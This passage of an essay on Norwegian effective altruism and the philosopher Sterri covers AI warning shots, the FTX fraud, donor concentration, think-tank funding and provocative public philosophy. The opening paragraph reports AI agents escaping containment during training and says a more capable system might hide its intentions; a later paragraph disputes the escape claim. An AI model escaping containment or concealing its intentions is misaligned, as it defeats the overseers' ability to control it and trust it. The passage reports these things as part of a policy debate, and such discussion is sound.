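Some warnings came before mass unemployment. Wig pointed to AI agents that had escaped their containment systems during training. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on how people had used its models for weapons development, surveillance and fraud. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. These events count against the fear that there would be no warning shots, although a more capable system might still hide its intentions.

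People can also dispute what a warning means. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, agreed with much of what Wig said but told Kræmer and Rønning that it was an exaggeration to describe the agents as almost human. He said developers had built them to cooperate and to try to hack, so they hacked when someone gave them that task. This is close to the reaction Sterri and Skjelbred predicted, in which people treat an alarming event as an ordinary engineering matter.

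Mímir Kristjánsson, a member of parliament for the left-wing party Rødt, thought it remarkable that the warnings had no consequences. Kristjánsson (2026) wrote in *Kappløpet mot apokalypsen* ("The race towards the apocalypse") that the American companies are trapped in a race with one another and with China, and that slowing down would burst an investment bubble. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of nearly 10,000 billion kroner in AI investment in 2026. If he is right about the race, that supports Sterri and Skjelbred's claim that warnings need a political force behind them. But their reply about investors is weaker if there is a bubble, because investors who pay for expected profits may fund dangerous models well before AI has replaced many workers.

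Campaigners already have a detailed ban to ask for. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to its current, safe uses. Governments would still need a reason to sign it.

Langsikt has favoured preventing accidents. Its *Innspill til ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (2023), a submission on the government's digital strategy, asked for a register of AI accidents and for public investigations of serious ones, like those Norway holds after transport accidents. It divided the risks into misuse, accidents and structural problems, and cited Sterri's 2022 essay on the economic transition under structural problems. A register would help engineers prevent the next accident and make it harder for a company to dismiss a serious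 failure as a glitch. The choice between preventing accidents and learning from them politically may therefore be less sharp than Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest.

### Critics of the focus on catastrophe

Kristjánsson mainly objects that talk of doomsday distracts from the harm AI already does. Others doubt the danger itself. Ingrid Glad, an AI researcher at the University of Oslo, gathered colleagues to discuss whether an AI doomsday is likely, and none of them believed AI would wipe out humanity. Glad could not imagine how it would happen, according to forskning.no's *Blir KI vår dommedag?* (2026) ("Will AI be our doomsday?"). Ludvig Lilleby Johansson, who left a consulting job to found the organisation Tryggere KI ("Safer AI"), suggested that AI could persuade people to start wars with one another. He also feared that whoever controls a very capable system would keep it for themselves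 and use it to automate warfare or make new weapons.

Johansson's scenarios could kill enormous numbers of people without killing everyone, so someone who agrees with Glad about extinction could still think they are worth preventing for the sake of people now alive. The critics' objections weaken the second argument more, because it depends on extinction or some other permanent loss. These were general disputes about AI, and no direct exchange between Sterri and a Norwegian critic has been found.

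AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for public oversight of algorithms, objects to how both optimists and pessimists frame the debate. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that extreme positions on either side undermine effective governance, and in their subtitle they reject a focus on "longtermist abstractions". They want attention on who is accountable for AI systems. Unlike Glad's group, they say they also take long-term risks seriously.

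This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Sterri's 2022 essay, which is about who holds power over AI and who gains from it. It applies more to the 2025 paper, because anyone who followed that paper might oppose protections that workers need now for the sake of a ban later. Langsikt's 2023 submission is easier to reconcile with AlgorithmWatch's demand. Langsikt asked the government to clarify when developers are responsible for accidents and misuse, so that courts could hold them strictly liable, that is, without proof of negligence. Such a rule would give a company a financial reason to prevent wrongful benefit decisions, as well as any catastrophe that the company and the courts would survive.

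## The FTX collapse and criticism of the movement

In November 2022, customers of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX couldn't pay and was bankrupt within days. Much of the money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors. He had met William MacAskill while a student at MIT, according to Tiku's *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* (2022). He later set up the Future Fund, a grantmaker that Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist* describes as part of the FTX Foundation. MacAskill advised the fund, and Nick Beckstead, whose thesis on the far future helped found longtermism, ran it. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the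 conviction and sentence and refused him a new trial, according to McGreevy's *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid to overturn 25 year prison sentence* (2026). He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

A limited search that did not cover Norwegian newspaper archives found no statement by Sterri about FTX. His monthly column in Dagbladet had ended the year before the collapse, so he no longer had a regular place to comment on it.

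Critics had attacked effective altruism long before 2022. In *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, Carmichael (2023) writes that the criminal charges intensified existing criticisms and suspicions. Two of these criticisms became especially common: that reasoning about expected value excuses wrongdoing, and that the movement depends on a few rich donors.

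### Can a good cause excuse fraud?

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the owner of an exchange secretly takes 40 million kroner from his customers and gives it to malaria prevention. At 40,000 kroner per life, he saves 1,000 children. The customers lose their savings, but none of them dies. Someone who judged acts only by their expected value could easily conclude that he should take the money.

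The same reasoning can favour extreme risks. For example, a donor with a billion kroner could repeatedly bet all of it on a game that doubles his money 51 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves him with nothing. Each round raises the expected amount by 2 per cent. After ten rounds it is about 1.2 billion, but he has only about one chance in a thousand of having any money left. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen in March 2022, Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing a hypothetical game with these odds and the whole world at stake.

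Bankman-Fried gambled with deposits that FTX's customers had not agreed to risk, which is more serious than a donor being reckless with his own fortune. He argued on appeal that he could have repaid them. The court found that this didn't matter, given the strong evidence of his role in the fraud, and it also upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*. The ruling fits the ordinary moral view that it is wrong to take someone's deposit and bet with it, even if you win.

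Members of the movement quickly condemned the fraud. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that "fraud is not something that we ever support", as quoted by Blockworks. This is a clear commitment, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the 40-million-kroner calculation. MacAskill had given part of an explanation a few months before the collapse in *What We Owe the Future*, where he warned that such calculations almost never justify harmful acts in practice. They tend to leave out the chance of getting caught, the harm to people who trusted you, and the damage to the cause. All of this happened with FTX, and charities were also left without money they had been promised.

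No Norwegian reply written after the collapse has been found, but Sterri and Moen's warning that people bend moral calculations in their own favour would support one. If the warning applies to a driver who passes a drowning child on his way to do good elsewhere, it should apply at least as much to a businessman who becomes richer and more admired by breaking the rules. This extends their argument, since they do not discuss fraud.

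It also has the same limit as their original argument, which lets an act-consequentialist break the norm when enough lives are at stake. By the same logic, fraud that did enough good would be right, at least in theory. Anyone who holds that fraud is never right, as Hubinger does, needs a moral rule that doesn't depend on consequences.

Effective altruists can adopt such a rule and still aim to do as much good as possible with their resources. That aim doesn't determine how they may acquire those resources, and it gives them no right to other people's. A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to the most effective charity she can find doesn't need a view on whether theft could ever be justified. The criticism is therefore much stronger against people who treat expected value as the whole of morality than against effective altruism in general.

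It is also hard to show that philosophy caused the fraud, since plenty of people have stolen from customers without a theory about maximising the good. Tiku's headline makes a different accusation, that the movement *shielded* Bankman-Fried from scrutiny. For years the movement had encouraged talented students to take well-paid jobs in finance and give much of the money away, and he was its greatest success. People who depended on his donations or had held him up as an example had reasons not to ask how he made his money. That would be a problem even if they all believed that fraud is always wrong.

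### A few rich donors

The movement's largest remaining funder also relies heavily on one fortune. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to QOSHE's *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025). It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Funding for existential risk research is similarly concentrated. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps donors choose among organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival, expected to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round. All of the more than one hundred grants listed for that round come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, either alone or with Moskovitz.

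The German journalist Nicolas Killian criticised this kind of influence in Die Zeit in March 2024. His article, which a reader translated as *The billionaire and the apocalypse*, describes how Moskovitz fears that AI will destroy humanity and spends millions to prevent it. Moskovitz may be right about AI, but researchers elsewhere who think other dangers matter more have few places to apply, and organisations in several countries could close if one couple changed their minds.

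The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets "recommenders" make part of the decision about grants. In the first half of 2023, six recommenders estimated how useful additional money would be to each applicant. An algorithm then allocated money according to each recommender's estimates in turn, so an applicant could win a grant with only one enthusiastic recommender. This protects unusual projects from a cautious majority. The donors still decided how much weight to give each recommender and could adjust the final amounts.

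The closest thing to a Norwegian reply is Effective Altruism Norway's post about its own democracy. The association's members elect its board, and the public gave the 110 million kroner that Gi Effektivt has raised. These facts count against the idea that effective altruism in Norway exists only because of billionaires. But 110 million kroner is roughly $10 million, about a sixth of what Tallinn and Moskovitz were expected to give in that single round in 2026. Most of the money given through Gi Effektivt goes to charities that help people or animals directly. Ordinary donors can keep that work going while research and political advocacy still depend on a few wealthy people.

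### The money in Norway

Open Philanthropy lists the aid grant to Langsikt and two grants to the Norwegian think tank Civita, described in *Civita aid policy program* and *Civita aid policy program 2025*. Good Ventures' *Civita — Aid Policy Program* (2023) gives the date of the first Civita grant. Open Philanthropy also supports the Norwegian animal welfare organisation Dyrevernalliansen. Langsikt has other foreign donors. The Gates Foundation lists a grant to it under its company name, *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS*, and another grant appears in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023).

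| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langsikt | Open Philanthropy | $484,000 over two years | Work on aid policy |
| Langsikt | Gates Foundation | $399,680 over 23 months, September 2024 | Defending the one per cent aid target and supporting effective programmes |
| Langsikt | Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute | $325,000 recommended, first half of 2023 | General support |
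| Civita | Open Philanthropy | 1.67 million kroner, September 2023 | More effective aid |
| Civita | Open Philanthropy | 2.51 million kroner, 2025 | More effective aid |
| Dyrevernalliansen | Open Philanthropy | 3.67 million kroner | Fish welfare |

The three grants to Langsikt total about $1.2 million, and Open Philanthropy gave 40 per cent of that. A further Open Philanthropy grant of $660,000, reportedly for AI safety policy, is unconfirmed. If it is real, Open Philanthropy's share rises to 61 per cent. These percentages exclude any donors who do not publish their grants.

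Grants of this size matter a great deal to Langsikt because it is small. Its operating income was 2.3 million kroner in 2023 and 5.8 million in 2024, according to the company data in *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS*. At the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used for Civita, the aid grant is worth about 2.6 million kroner a year, or 45 per cent of Langsikt's income in 2024, but this is only a rough comparison because the start date is uncertain. The $325,000 from the 2023 round is worth about 3.5 million kroner, more than Langsikt's income that year. Langsikt may have spread the money over several years, or received less than the fund recommended, since the fund warned that some grants might not happen.

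Effektiv Altruisme Norge, the Norwegian movement's association, was the charity that received that grant. Langsikt was just starting up, so it may have needed another organisation to accept the money. Either way, the movement helped finance Langsikt from the beginning and supplied its director. The Gates Foundation, by contrast, is a conventional global health funder, and its support shows that Langsikt's work on aid appeals to people outside effective altruism.

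The funders disclosed these grants, but a limited search found no donor list published by Langsikt. It also found no Norwegian criticism of the funding.

A critic could point to the aid debate, where Langsikt, a non-partisan think tank, and Civita, a centre-right one, both want Norway to prioritise its aid more strictly. Civita's Bakken and Thomsen cite an analysis by Langsikt. The agreement is weaker evidence for this position because the same American funder, Open Philanthropy, supports both think tanks to work on the question. Open Philanthropy probably chose people who already held these views, so the money may not have changed anyone's mind, but it did give them more time and staff to argue for them.

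Open Philanthropy's aid grants to the two think tanks total about 9.4 million kroner, while the Norwegian aid budget is around 50 billion. If the think tanks' work moved a thousandth of that budget to better programmes, it would redirect 50 million kroner, more than five times the value of the grants. This makes advocacy attractive to a donor who thinks in terms of expected value. Voters also have reason to want to know who pays for it, because small private grants can influence how the state spends very large sums.

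None of the grants' published purposes mentions Sterri, and the grants are not evidence of his views on aid, AI or effective altruism. His views on how a philosopher should take part in public debate are better documented.

### What philosophers may say in public

In 2017 Norwegians were debating whether to offer a blood test that can detect Down's syndrome early in pregnancy. Opponents feared a *sorteringssamfunn*, a society that sorts people before birth. The debate became much angrier when Sterri said that people with Down's syndrome cannot live full lives, partly because of the Norwegian word he used, *fullverdig*. It can describe a life that contains all the important human goods, but it literally means "of full worth", so many people could hear him as claiming that some people are worth less than others.

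Hofmann and Carson (2018), in *Filosofiens rolle i det offentlige ordskifte* ("The role of philosophy in public debate"), analysed what people wrote during the dispute. They welcomed the new interest in philosophy and thought the debate had brought unspoken intuitions into the open. But they warned that philosophers who provoke must show analytic restraint and withdraw claims they cannot support, or philosophy becomes a new sophism, an art of misleading people.

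Sterri answered them in the same journal in November 2018, in *Provokativ offentlig filosofi* ("Provocative public philosophy"). He wrote that public philosophy aims to give people philosophical insight by taking part in public debate, and he contrasted a provocative approach with a cautious one. He defended the provocative approach against critics' charges that it is harmful and imperialistic, makes people trust philosophers less and creates too much noise. He also replied to several objections to his claim about Down's syndrome and tested his own contribution against the criteria he had proposed. He acknowledged weaknesses in the debate but concluded that provocative public philosophy is a model to follow.

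Sterri's critics Hofmann and Carson accept his main argument for provocation, that it can make people examine beliefs they had never had to defend. The harder issue is that provocation can hurt some people more than others. Most readers could treat the dispute as an interesting argument, while people with Down's syndrome and their parents had to hear strangers discuss whether a life with the syndrome was a full one. A philosopher can reduce that harm by choosing words more carefully, often without weakening the argument.

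In his academic papers on emergencies and job losses, Sterri is similarly willing to state unwelcome conclusions. Objections to those papers come mostly from other philosophers or from the authors themselves. The 2018 article is different because people had objected to something he had said in public, and he had to answer for the effects of his remarks as well as their logic.

The worry about trust is more serious for effective altruism than for a columnist. Readers may learn something about consequentialism from a philosopher who says that fraud could be right in some imaginary case, but if the philosopher also manages other people's donations, the donors have good reason to ask whether the case is imaginary. Donors need to hear a flat statement like Hubinger's, that effective altruists never support fraud, even if it would add little to a seminar discussion.
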